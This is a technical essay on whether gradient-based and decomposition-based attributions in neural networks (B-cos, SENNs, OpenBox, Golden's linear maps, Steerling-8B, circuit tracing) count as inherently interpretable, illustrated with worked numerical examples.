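In a logistic regression with a coefficient of 0.7, the marginal effect on the predicted probability is 0.175 for someone at 0.5 and 0.063 for someone at 0.9. The gradient of the log-odds is 0.7 for both. The same model therefore has a gradient that is constant because of the model's form and a gradient that varies from person to person, depending on whether the analyst differentiates the log-odds or the probability.

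Another of Molnar's examples is linear regression. Suppose a model predicts a house's price, in thousands, as 50 + 2·area + 10·rooms. It predicts 280 for a house with an area of 100 and 3 rooms, and 250 for the average house, which has an area of 80 and 4 rooms. Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's difference from its average gives 2 × 20 = 40 for area and 10 × (−1) = −10 for rooms, which add up to the difference of 30. These are also the features' Shapley values, which come from game theory and average what each feature adds over every order in which the features could be added. Most people class Shapley values as post-hoc and model-agnostic. Integrated gradients with the average house as its baseline also gives 40 and −10.

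His remaining example is a large ensemble of decision trees, which is not usually considered interpretable. If an analyst limits each tree to a single split, the ensemble becomes a sum of one-feature effects that anyone can plot. The model is then interpretable by design, but its gradient explains nothing about it, because each tree is a step function whose slope is zero everywhere except at the step.

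Molnar advises accepting the fuzziness and mixing approaches. He also suggests asking whether an approach makes the whole model interpretable, some of its parts, or only its individual predictions. This is sensible for an analyst choosing a tool, but it helps less for someone deciding whether to trust a heatmap. The categories overlap in linear regression because the model is so simple that several methods return the same numbers. In a deep network those methods return different numbers, so it matters again which of them the model's design supports.

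### Other places to draw the line

In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) distinguish explanations drawn from a model's inner workings, including its parameters and gradients, from post-hoc techniques such as LIME, which use only inputs and outputs. This rule puts the gradient of any neural network in the same category as regression coefficients, however the network was trained. But Hechtlinger's method of estimating a gradient, which changes a feature slightly and runs the model again, also uses only inputs and outputs, so the same derivative would be post-hoc or not depending on how someone obtained it.

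Pinto and Paquette also adopt a more useful idea from earlier work, that an explanation interprets evidence from the model, such as a weight or a gradient. This evidence has no meaning until someone says how the model uses it. Each set of evidence has an "explanatory potential", the share of the model's predictions it could account for. The weights in a class activation map, for example, are exact evidence about the last layer but leave out every layer below.

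Their own network detects students who exploit a tutoring program, often by guessing or extracting answers from its hints. It predicts from one convolutional layer, whose filters are its only learned weights. A penalty of |w² − w| on each weight w, which is zero only at 0 and 1, pushes every filter towards a readable pattern of actions that are either present or absent. The design combines a restricted architecture with a training penalty, so it would be hard to say which makes the model interpretable.

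Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, note that the two labels have no formal definitions. They call a pricing model interpretable if it meets a list of requirements that suit insurance. For instance, it must describe exactly how each feature affects the price and how features interact, and should use few features. Developers can meet a requirement by restricting the form of the model or by adding a penalty to the loss, and nobody has to understand every parameter. This definition is more precise than "interpretable by design", though it applies only where a profession can agree on such a list.

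### What happened to attention

Jacovi and Goldberg caution that inherent interpretability is a claim to test, and attention weights are a well-known precedent. In older text models, a recurrent network read a sentence word by word and produced a vector at each position. An attention layer then gave each position a weight and added up the weighted vectors. Many researchers interpreted these weights as the importance of the words. Madsen and colleagues cite five studies that criticise such explanations as unfaithful.

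Attention weights accurately describe how the layer combines its input vectors. Its output is a weighted sum of them, and overwriting a weight changes that output. But the vector at one position can carry information from other positions, because the recurrent network has already mixed them. In the phrase "not good", the vector for "good" may hold the meaning of both words. If that vector gets a weight of 0.9, a heatmap highlights "good", even though "not" may have decided the prediction.

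Attention passes Gao and colleagues' test because its weights are part of the model's computation, but it still fails as an explanation in terms of words. The error is in how people interpret the weights. Anyone who enlarges a class activation map to fit a photograph and reads it as a map of pixels risks making the same error.

Madsen and colleagues give a second example, neural module networks, which answer a question by assembling a small program from sub-networks. One sub-network might find the relevant items, another filter them and a third pick the largest number. A person can read the program, but each sub-network is itself a black box, and there is little guarantee that the one called "filter" does any filtering. In both examples, the designers made a claim about the whole model after constraining one part of it.

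They are just as critical of post-hoc methods. Researchers keep proposing ways to measure the importance of features, and others keep debunking them. Several studies have found that the same method can be faithful for one task and model and unfaithful for another. If so, faithfulness depends on both the method and the model, and knowing only that a method uses gradients, or only that the model is a B-cos network, is not enough to determine whether an explanation is faithful.

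### Three further paradigms

As an alternative, Madsen and colleagues propose keeping general-purpose networks but training them with explanation in mind. They describe three ways to do this, which they call paradigms.

In the first, "learn-to-faithfully-explain", developers choose an explanation method and optimise the model to make that method faithful. The method may be identical to one used on finished models, but Madsen and colleagues say that "it's not post-hoc" in this setting. It isn't intrinsic in their sense either, because the explanation doesn't come from the architecture. Saliency-guided training seems to fit, since it takes the ordinary gradient and trains the network to depend little on features with low gradients. Ross and colleagues' penalty fits less well, because it trains the gradient to agree with an annotator, who may be wrong about how the model works.

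The second paradigm makes faithfulness easy to measure. Erasure tests are hard to interpret on an ordinary network because it wasn't trained on inputs with missing parts, so its output may change because of the gaps themselves. Developers can avoid this by hiding random parts of the input during training. Anyone can then score a proposed ranking of the features, or search for the ranking with the best score. Earlier work did this with RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, without changing its architecture. The search can be slow because there are so many possible rankings. Under this approach, a gradient is one candidate, and if it scores well, it doesn't matter whether it was computed after training.

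Models of the third kind, called "self-explaining", write their own explanations in words, as chatbots do. They are unrelated to SENNs, despite the similar name. Madsen and colleagues regard this paradigm as dangerous. The people who write the training examples don't know how the model reaches its answers, so training rewards explanations that sound convincing.

### Training a model to tolerate erasure

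The main recent example of the first paradigm comes from Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*. Srinivas had earlier helped to show that training leaves logit gradients largely arbitrary. The explanation in this case isn't a gradient. It is a mask m that marks each feature of an input x as important (1) or unimportant (0). To erase the unimportant features, the method replaces them with values q drawn from a fixed distribution Q, which gives

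xₛ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ q

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. The explanation is the mask with the fewest ones for which the average of ‖f(xₛ) − f(x)‖₁ is at most ε. In words, it is the smallest part of the input that preserves the prediction.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 for "camel" and 0.05 for "cow", and ε is 0.1. If painting the sky grey changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, the distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the mask can leave out the sky. A more fragile classifier might change to 0.60 and 0.40 because its training photographs contained no grey skies. The distance is then 0.70, so the mask has to include the sky even though the sky is irrelevant to which animal is in the photograph.

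Bhalla and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is to fill in the sky realistically with a generative model, but that model may be biased and is itself hard to interpret. They choose the second, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), which tunes the classifier so that erasing irrelevant regions does not change its predictions.

Nobody knows in advance which regions are irrelevant, so the procedure alternates between finding masks and adapting the model. To find the masks, it minimises

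‖m‖₁ + λ₁ ‖f(x) − f(xₛ)‖₁

which rewards small masks that leave the prediction alone. To adapt the model, it starts from a copy of the original classifier and trains the copy to give the same answer for the masked and the full image, while staying close to the original's predictions.

Their theory also defines a correct answer. The "signal" of an input is the smallest part that contains all the available information about the label, and the rest, the "distractor", contains none. If sand predicts camels in the data, the sand is part of the signal. Bhalla and colleagues prove that the masks recover the signal exactly when the classifier is the best possible predictor and is robust to erasure with Q. The signal must also not be redundant. If a camel's head and its hump each identified the animal with certainty, the smallest mask that preserves the prediction would keep only one of them, but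 the signal would include both.

The theorem compares masks with the data, and a mask that describes the data correctly can still misdescribe a model. If a poor classifier relies only on the sand and not on the camel, a faithful explanation should highlight only the sand. Assuming a perfect predictor removes this difference, but real classifiers are imperfect.

DiET also produces a second model. Bhalla and colleagues say they intend to explain the original model, and they report that the second closely approximates it. Rudin's objection applies when the second model is used to explain the original, because it can reach the same predictions in a different way. If the developers deploy the second model instead of the original, the objection disappears. Whether the masks are post-hoc therefore depends partly on which model is deployed.

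### A definition relative to an attribution and its interventions

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, published *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* in August 2026. Andreas Madsen is an author of both this paper and the one on new paradigms. The Guide Labs paper defines a model as inherently interpretable only with respect to a named attribution and a named family of interventions, not as a whole. The definition also requires the model's training to produce models that meet five conditions.

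The first condition, nativeness, is that the variables in the attribution take part in computing the output. This is weaker than it sounds because it concerns what the explanation is about, whereas Gao and colleagues' test concerns the explanation's components. Pixels always take part in the computation, so an ordinary classifier's heatmap meets the condition even though the numbers in the heatmap don't affect the prediction.

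The second is agreement. The attribution has to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change that the attribution implies, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for every intervention in the family, where ξ is a chosen tolerance. The product x₁x₂ at (2, 3) shows why the family has to be named. Gradient times input, with (6, 6), meets the condition perfectly for setting one feature to zero and fails it for setting both to zero. For integrated gradients, with (3, 3), it is the other way round.

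The third condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the interventions. For example, erasing part of a photograph is valid if the network was trained on photographs with missing parts. If it was trained only on complete photographs, its output may change because the hole itself is unfamiliar.

The fourth and fifth conditions are most relevant to variables inside the model. Interpretation means that the human description of a variable is accurate. Guide Labs gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The attribution may correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but the label is misleading. Coverage means that the attributed variables account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, and that the developers report the remainder. The −2 that FullGrad assigned to a bias in the earlier ReLU example is such a remainder.

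According to Guide Labs, ordinary gradients fail on agreement. A gradient describes infinitesimal changes, but a person looking at a heatmap usually wants to know what would happen without a certain word or object. The gradient predicts this only if the model is approximately linear over the whole change. Ordinary training does not reward this linearity, and someone who receives the finished model may not be able to tell how linear it is. An attribution is supposed to spare the user from having to delete the word and run the model again.

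Hechtlinger's film-review classifier was nearly linear, so its gradient may well have predicted the effect of removing a word. The classifier still wouldn't count as inherently interpretable, because nothing in its training made it linear. The definition still depends on design, but ties it to a result that others can measure. An input gradient can qualify under this definition if training reliably makes the model close to linear over the changes that matter.

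### How the definition applies to Guide Labs' own model

Steerling-8B is a language model with about eight billion parameters that learns by filling in masked words. Just before its last layer, a concept module splits the model's internal vector h into three parts. The first, k̂, adds up contributions from about 33,000 concepts that have human-readable labels. The second, û, does the same for about three times as many concepts that have no labels, and the residual ε is whatever remains. The last layer is linear, so the logit for a word y with weights W_y is

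ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

Guide Labs says that a bottleneck of this kind gives exact agreement. That is correct if one changes a single concept's contribution and keeps everything else fixed, including the residual ε. But ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, so k̂, û and ε add up to h whichever concepts the module selects. Guide Labs recognises that a large residual could make the decomposition exact but "practically vacuous", and it trains the model to keep the residual small.

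After the final stage of training, concepts accounted for 89 per cent of the total size of the three terms. This figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so it overstates how much of a prediction a person could read. Removing the residual would by definition have raised the figure to 100 per cent, but Guide Labs judged that the model would lose too much capability.

The company's tests of steering show why validity is a separate condition. To steer the model towards a concept, a user adds the concept's vector to its internal layers. This worked poorly after the main training run, especially for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributes the failure to the absence of such additions during training, although the concept vectors had always been part of the model's computation. In a controlled comparison, brief training with added vectors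 raised the average score for expressing the concept from 1.21 to 1.24 and for fluency from 0.99 to 1.14, both on a scale from 0 to 2. The model also responded at lower strengths.

Steerling-8B computes its attributions to input words with integrated gradients, the same method people apply to finished networks. The baseline is the vector for a masked word. Guide Labs argues that this baseline, unlike a vector of zeros, represents missing information because the model saw masked words throughout its training. The scores are post-hoc by the criterion of timing but could be intrinsic by Guide Labs' definition.

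Two doubts remain about these scores. Guide Labs says the path from the baseline to the word runs through states the model has been trained on, but training covers only the two ends of the path, a masked word and an actual word, and not a vector halfway between them. The published formula can also be read in two ways. If it moves one word along the path and holds the others fixed, the word's score equals the effect of masking it, which could also be measured with a single run of the model. If all the words move together, as is usual, the scores add up to the effect of masking everything and may not predict the effect of masking one word. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern the concept module, so they don't measure how well the scores agree with the effects of masking.

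The design lowers performance somewhat, but it is hard to tell by how much. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged about 58 per cent. After instruction training the gap was wider, with Steerling-8B at 33.6 per cent and five such models at about 45 per cent.

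### When the gradient is the prediction

None of these definitions requires a model to compute its prediction from its input gradient. A gradient used this way would be intrinsic in the strictest sense, and learned interatomic potentials do use it this way. These are neural networks that chemists and physicists use to simulate molecules and materials. The network takes the positions of the atoms and returns their energy. The force on each atom is minus the derivative of the energy with respect to that atom's position, and the simulation uses the forces to move the atoms. Developers often train the network on known forces as well as energies, so the gradient appears in the loss too.

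Take two atoms at a distance r, with the energy

E = (r − 1)²

At r = 1.5 the energy is 0.25. The derivative is 2(r − 1) = 1, so the force is −1, which pulls the atoms back towards a distance of 1.

As an account of the energy, this gradient correctly indicates that stretching the bond by 0.01 raises the energy by about 0.01, but it doesn't explain the total energy of 0.25. Gradient times input gives 1.5, which is six times too much. Integrated gradients gives 0.25 with a baseline of r = 1, where the energy is zero, because the average slope between 1 and 1.5 is 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. In physics, this is the work needed to stretch the bond.

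The gradient can't explain the force because it is the thing to be explained. Put three atoms in a line at positions 0, 1.5 and 3, and let each neighbouring pair have the energy above. Both bonds are stretched. The left one pulls the middle atom with a force of −1 and the right one with a force of +1, so the total force is 0. The gradient correctly gives 0, but this is the same number as the prediction. To explain why the atom stays still, we need the two separate pulls, which the total doesn't contain.

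A linear regression multiplies its coefficients by the features and adds up the results, so a reader can compare each feature's contribution with the prediction. An interatomic potential uses its gradient even more directly, but it outputs the whole gradient rather than adding up its parts.

The strict reading also depends on how software runs a model. In a bias-free ReLU network, the output equals the gradient multiplied by the input. A programmer could therefore compute every class score with a backward pass, and the network would then meet the strictest standard even though its predictions and heatmaps would not change.

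### Classifiers that use their own maps

A classifier could also use its gradient map in its decision by computing the map in a first pass, multiplying the image by it, and classifying the result in a second pass. Li and colleagues' guided attention networks do part of this, but they use the map only to compute the training loss.

If a classifier did this for every prediction, overwriting the map would change the output. But the map would be the gradient of the first pass, not of the final output. For example, if the first pass computes x² from a single feature x, its gradient is 2x. If the second pass multiplies this gradient by x, the output is 2x², whose gradient is 4x. At x = 3, the map is 6 and the gradient of the output is 12. The map therefore affects the decision but doesn't show how the decision would respond to a change in the input.

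Some networks already feed back a different kind of mask. In what Madsen and colleagues call joint amortized explanation methods, one network selects features and a second predicts from only those features. This does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because the selecting network often learns to encode the prediction in its choice. It could select the top left pixel for every cat and the bottom right pixel for every dog, and the second network could then predict the class from the pixel's position. The mask would determine the prediction without showing the evidence for it. A gradient map carries a similar risk because it depends on the whole image, so a region that it sets to zero can still affect the decision by changing the map elsewhere.

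### The cases against the criteria

The table applies four criteria to the models discussed so far. The second column is "yes" if the attribution relies on a general method alone, with nothing in the model's design or training to support it. The third shows whether the numbers in the attribution help compute the prediction. The last lists the interventions whose effects the attribution predicts exactly, whatever weights the model has learned. It leaves out infinitesimal changes because any gradient predicts their effects exactly.

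A guarantee in the last column may be of little practical use. In a B-cos network without normalisation layers, for example, contributions correctly predict only the effect of rescaling the whole input. But the image encoding pairs each colour value with its complement, so the six values of a pixel always add up to 3, and a rescaled input isn't a valid encoding of any photograph.

| Model and attribution | Computed after training | Method independent of design | Used in computing the prediction | Agreement with named interventions guaranteed |
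|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, coefficients | No, training estimates them, though a later backward pass returns the same numbers | No | Yes | Yes, for any change to the features |
| Ordinary network, integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | No | Only for replacing the whole input with the baseline |
| CAM network, class activation map | Yes | No | Yes, in the last layer | For changes to the last feature maps, not to pixels |
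| Bias-free ReLU network, gradient times input | Yes | No | Yes, one layer at a time | For rescaling the whole input, and for changes that leave the same units active |
| B-cos network, contributions | Yes | No | Yes, one layer at a time | Without normalisation layers, only for rescaling the whole input |
| Self-explaining network (SENN), coefficients | Yes | No | Yes | For overwriting a coefficient; for changes to the input, only encouraged |
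| Gradient-penalised network, gradient | Yes, and during it | No | No | None; only encouraged near the training data |
| Interatomic potential, force | Yes, and often during it | No, but the aim is to predict forces | Yes, it is the prediction | None for movements of finite size |

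## Whether an exact decomposition is enough

The contributions in a B-cos network add up to its output, and Groß and colleagues say this makes their explanations faithful. Anyone can check the sum, but its exactness does not settle whether the attribution is intrinsic. Researchers have computed exact decompositions of networks that nobody built to be explained. A single output also has many exact decompositions, which can attribute it to completely different features.

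### The linear regions of a ReLU network

Take the small ReLU network from earlier:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂)

Each of its two units is either active or inactive, so there are four cases, and in each case the network is a linear formula with an offset:

| First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ − x₂ − 2 |
| Active | Inactive | 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₂ |
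| Inactive | Inactive | 0 |

These four formulas and the conditions for being active are the whole network. Within each region, the input gradient is the list of coefficients in that region's formula.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, compute such formulas for trained classifiers. Their method, OpenBox, records which units are active for an input. It multiplies the weights leaving each unit by 1 if the unit is active and by 0 if it isn't, then multiplies the layers together. This gives one matrix Ŵ and one offset b̂, and the predicted probabilities are

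F(x) = softmax(Ŵx + b̂)

Each row of Ŵ holds the coefficients for one class. Chu and colleagues prove that all inputs with the same active units lie in one convex region with flat sides, where Ŵ and b̂ are constant. OpenBox works on any trained network with piecewise linear units, without changing its architecture or training.

The number of regions can be much smaller than the theoretical maximum. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on artificial data. It could have had 2²² regions, about 4.2 million, but it had 266. They also trained two networks with ten hidden units on pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. These had 78 and 23 regions out of a possible 1,024. Whether a unit is active depends heavily on the units before it, so most combinations of active and inactive units never occur.

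Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test pictures from each pair. OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities on every picture. LIME's linear models didn't, and some of the values they gave as probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox repeats the network's own arithmetic, so a perfect match was almost certain. The match confirms that the software works and is exact, but not that the coefficients are a good explanation.

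The coefficients were sometimes hard to read. For ankle boots and bags, they highlighted sensible parts of the picture, such as the heel, and were about as clear as those of a logistic regression. For coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart, they were cluttered. Chu and colleagues then retrained the network with its weights constrained to be non-negative and sparse. The new coefficients clearly highlighted the collar of a coat and the shoulder of a pullover, while test accuracy fell only from 86.8 to 86.7 per cent. The decomposition was exact both times, so the improvement came from the constraints.

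An exact formula also doesn't explain why it applies at a given input. At the input (1.5, 1), the first unit in the example receives 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and is inactive. The output is therefore x₂ = 1, and x₁ has a coefficient of zero. Raising x₁ to 3 activates the unit and increases the output to 3, so the unit was inactive because x₁ was too low. Chu and colleagues address this by also reporting the coefficients of the region's boundaries. Here the relevant boundary is x₁ − x₂ = 1, with coefficients (1, −1). A region in a deep network can have many boundaries, so the full explanation is longer than one number per feature.

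### A language model as a linear map

The biotechnology company Arcadia Science (2025) traces the idea of exact linear descriptions from simple ReLU networks without biases, through image models, to large language models. Language models are harder to describe this way because they contain smooth nonlinear functions, attention and normalisation. A single linear formula describes a ReLU network throughout a region of inputs, but a language model has no such regions.

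*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) avoids this problem with the stop-gradient. Each operation in these models can be written as A(x)·x, where A(x) depends on the input. Golden treats every A(x) as a constant during the backward pass, as Böhle and colleagues do with the scaling factors of B-cos units. For example, he holds the attention weights constant in an attention layer and the denominator constant in a normalisation layer.

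One of the smooth functions is Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid rises gradually from 0 to 1. At x = 2 the sigmoid is about 0.88, so the output is 1.76. If software treats the sigmoid as a constant when differentiating, the derivative is 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 reproduces the output. The true derivative is about 1.09, because the sigmoid also rises with x, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76.

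For a whole model, the modified backward pass gives one matrix Jᵢ for each token of the prompt (a token is a word or part of a word). If xᵢ is the embedding of token i, the vector that represents it inside the model, then

y = Σᵢ Jᵢxᵢ

where y is the output vector from which the model chooses the next token. In a later version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden reports this result for models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, which has 14 billion parameters. The relative error was below 10⁻¹³, roughly the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The ordinary derivatives, multiplied by the same embeddings, came nowhere near the output. None of these models needed further training.

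Golden then used the matrices to study how the models make predictions. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". A singular value decomposition splits each matrix into pairs of directions, one in the input and one in the output, and gives each pair a strength. A few pairs accounted for most of each matrix. When Golden translated the strongest output directions into words, they included "most" and "first". The input directions included "bridge" and "Marin", along with words with no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, the directions for early layers were unintelligible, but words related to bridges appeared clearly by layer 25.

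The matrices could also steer the models. Golden computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied it inside a model that was processing a different phrase. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes the steering as evidence that the matrices capture real semantic content, though these are pilot results with one example for each of three models.

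The map is exact only at the prompt for which it was computed. Golden calls it "pointwise" linear and says the matrices become extremely different a short distance away. He considers this less of a problem for language models, because real inputs are always sequences of actual tokens, so the points in between don't matter. But asking what would happen if the prompt said "tunnel" instead of "bridge" means asking about another actual sequence, which has its own matrices.

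### Many exact answers

The dynamic weights (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1) all reproduce the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), as in the SENN example. This freedom isn't peculiar to the product. At a single input, the weights w for one output have to satisfy only one equation:

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = f(x)

With 784 pixels, one can choose 783 weights freely and set the last one to make the sum correct, provided its pixel isn't zero.

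There is even a recipe that works for every model:

w = f(x)·x / ‖x‖²

Multiplying these weights by the features and summing gives f(x)·‖x‖²/‖x‖², which is f(x). For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the weights are about (0.92, 1.38) and the contributions are 1.85 and 4.15, which add up to 6. The recipe uses nothing about the model except its output, so it would give the same explanation for x₁x₂ as for 3x₁, since both equal 6 at this point.

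Groß and colleagues define dynamic linearity as the property that f(x) = W(x)x, where W(x) depends only on the input and the model's parameters. By the recipe, every function that returns zero for an input of zero has this property. They obviously intend the weights to come from the network's own calculations, but the definition doesn't require this, and even those calculations can give more than one possible W(x).

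Llama 3 provides a real case. Its feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers, use units that multiply two numbers:

Swish(Wx) · Zx

Here W and Z are learned weights. Golden holds the first factor constant and differentiates the second. One could equally hold Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish constant and differentiate the rest of the first factor. Suppose Wx = x₁, Zx = x₂, and the input is (2, 3). The output is then 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Golden's choice credits all 5.28 to x₂, while the alternative credits all of it to x₁. Both choices are exact and use numbers that the model computes.

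The recipe also helps check what Golden's matrices show. Applied to a whole prompt, it gives each token a matrix with a single pair of directions. The output direction is y, which translates into likely next words, and the input direction is the token's own embedding. The recipe would produce "most" on one side and "bridge" on the other without any information about how the model connected them. Its matrix would also steer a model, because applying it adds a multiple of the internal state from "The Golden Gate", and adding such a vector is the usual way to steer models. The recipe can't produce the weaker directions in Golden's matrices, so they are better evidence about the model's calculations.

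OpenBox doesn't have this freedom, because its formula has to hold throughout a region, not just at one input, and two different linear formulas can't agree everywhere in a region. Ŵ and b̂ are therefore the only weights and bias that give the network's logits there, though the softmax argument still applies to them.

### One B-cos unit

A B-cos unit shows how much the choice of decomposition matters. The badly aligned unit from before, with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), has a cosine of 0.6 and an output of 1.8.

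Böhle and colleagues hold one factor of the cosine constant, which gives contributions of 1.8 and 0. The true gradient, (0.984, −0.288), gives 2.952 and −1.152, which also add up to 1.8 because doubling the input doubles the output. For the same reason, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives 2.952 and −1.152.

Another exact answer comes from the way Böhle and colleagues first write the unit. When the cosine is positive, its output is

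‖x‖ · cos(x, ŵ)²

If software holds the whole cosine constant, it differentiates only the length ‖x‖. The derivative of the length is x/‖x‖ = (0.6, 0.8), so the weights are 0.36 times this, or (0.216, 0.288). The contributions are 0.648 and 1.152, the same as the recipe gives.

| Attribution | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor of the cosine held constant (B-cos contributions) | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
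| True gradient times input | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
| Whole cosine held constant | 0.648 | 1.152 | 1.8 |
| Fall in output when that feature alone becomes zero | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

Setting the second feature to zero turns the input to (3, 0), which is perfectly aligned with the weights, so the output rises from 1.8 to 3. This means the second feature was lowering the output by 1.2. The true gradient gives the right direction and nearly the right amount. The B-cos contribution of 0 misses the effect, and the last decomposition attributes most of the output to the second feature even though that feature was reducing it.

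The B-cos contributions do correctly show that setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by exactly 1.8, while the true gradient's 2.952 is far too high. They also correctly describe the unit's weighted sum, in which the second feature has a weight of zero. That feature influences the output only through the scaling factor, which the stop-gradient removes from the explanation. The dynamic weights therefore show what the unit added up, but finding out how the second feature affected the result requires the gradient or an experiment. A heatmap's reader may want to know either, and the fact that the contributions sum to 1.8 doesn't determine which.

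### The reply from alignment

The designers of B-cos networks don't rely on exactness alone. Böhle and colleagues accept that a linear transform accurately summarises any ReLU network at a given input, but say these summaries are generally unintuitive and score poorly in tests. Groß and colleagues argue that the decomposition of a B-cos network has content "beyond formal exactness". They say the pressure to align makes the dynamic weights show which patterns the network has learned to respond to, which ReLU weights don't generally show.

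The argument from alignment is much better than the one from exactness because it could turn out to be false. A B-cos network with random weights decomposes exactly before any training, but there is no reason for those weights to resemble an object. That argument therefore depends on what training has done.

It also has some mathematical support that its defenders don't mention. Write c for the cosine and x̂ for the input scaled to length 1. For a single unit with a positive cosine, the true gradient differs from the dynamic weights by

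(B − 1) · cᴮ⁻¹ · (ŵ − c·x̂)

The three decompositions in the table agree when the weights align perfectly with the input, because c is then 1 and ŵ equals x̂. For example, if a unit has weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4), its dynamic weights, its true gradient and the weights obtained by holding the whole cosine constant are all (0.6, 0.8).

Even when the weights are well aligned with the input, the gradient differs from the dynamic weights. Relative to the length of the dynamic weights, the difference has length (B − 1)·√(1 − c²). With B = 2, this is 80 per cent at a cosine of 0.6, 44 per cent at 0.9 and 14 per cent at 0.99. Raising B favours alignment during training but also multiplies whatever difference remains. Perfect alignment also doesn't make the contributions equal to the effects of removal. In the aligned unit, the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2, but setting the first feature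 to zero lowers the output by 2.44 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3.92. Removing a feature also turns the input away from the weights, and the contributions don't include the resulting loss.

The resemblance between a row of W(x) and the object in the photograph is weaker evidence for the reply than it looks, because the recipe's weights are proportional to the input and would reproduce any photograph perfectly for any class. The grid pointing game is a better test. The recipe would score about 11 per cent, because it divides the credit the same way for every class. B-cos contributions scored around 90 per cent, so they evidently depend on the class and not just on the image.

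The comparison between exponents is even better evidence, since Arya and colleagues' converted networks localised far better with B = 2 than with B = 1, although both decompositions were exact. Böhle and colleagues found a similar effect in two small classification problems that share a cluster of points. With a high enough B, the best weights for that cluster were the same in both problems, so those weights described the cluster itself and not just how it differed from the other class.

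These results support the claim that alignment gives the weights a clearer meaning, but alignment isn't the only way to do that. In the coat and pullover example, Chu and colleagues got readable coefficients from a ReLU network by making its weights non-negative and sparse. The reply also doesn't extend to the claim that a contribution measures a feature's effect. In the badly aligned unit, the second feature's contribution is zero because its weight is zero. That describes the weight correctly, but the feature still lowers the output by 1.2.

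### Exact attributions in a replacement model

An attribution can also be exact for a model other than the one it is meant to explain. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes such a method, which decomposes a replacement model instead of the original language model. The replacement model swaps the original's feed-forward layers for a separate set of units trained to imitate them. Only a few of these units are active at a time, so that people can interpret them more easily.

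For a given prompt, the replacement model uses the original's attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants. It adds a correction wherever the new units fail to reproduce the original's values. With the constants and corrections fixed, the input to each new unit is an exact sum of contributions from earlier units, the tokens and the corrections. Researchers can then draw a graph of which units affected which.

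The corrections guarantee that the replacement model agrees with the original on that prompt, however poor the imitation is. Suppose the original computes x₁x₂ and the imitation computes x₁ + x₂. At (2, 3) the imitation gives 5, so the correction is 1, and the contributions 2, 3 and 1 add up to the original's output, 6. A large correction at least shows that the graph leaves much of the calculation unexplained. Guide Labs' residual has the same purpose.

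Even if the correction is small or zero on one prompt, the new units may not work in the same way as the layers they replace. For example, an imitation that computes 3x₁ needs no correction at (2, 3), because it gives 6, as the original does. Its attribution is exact and complete, and it assigns everything to x₁. The mistake shows up only on another input, such as (2, 4), where the original gives 8 and the imitation still gives 6.

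Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here, since people still use the original language model. Ameisen and colleagues trained the replacement afterwards, and nobody had designed the original to match it. An exact decomposition of the replacement makes it easier to find a hypothesis about the original, but the hypothesis still needs a test. Ameisen and colleagues test such hypotheses by changing activations in the original model and checking whether it responds as the graph suggests. Steerling-8B differs because its concept module is part of the model that people use.

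### What exactness needs

The contributions in a linear regression also add up to the output, but people trust the coefficients because they are the same for every input. In a ReLU network, the coefficients hold within one region of input space. The dynamic weights of a B-cos unit hold for all inputs whose cosine with the unit's weights has the same absolute value, and Golden's matrices hold for one prompt. The fewer inputs share a set of weights, the less we learn about the model from an exact sum, and when the weights hold for only one input, we learn only the output.

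An exact attribution therefore needs a stated range of inputs over which its weights remain valid. OpenBox can supply this range because it computes the boundaries of each region. If the weights change with almost any change of input, the method's designers need to fix a rule for choosing among the exact decompositions before they see the results. "Hold the sigmoid constant" is such a rule, but it needs a justification beyond producing the correct total. For B-cos networks, the justification is alignment, which others can measure by calculating the cosines in the network. For SENNs, it is the penalty that pushes the coefficients towards the true gradient.

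For the attribution to count as intrinsic, the architecture or training also has to make that justification true of the model people use. OpenBox's coefficients for an unconstrained network are exact and unique, but training did nothing to make the regions large or the coefficients readable. There is a stronger case for calling the constrained network's coefficients intrinsic, because Chu and colleagues restricted the weights before training to make the coefficients understandable to people.

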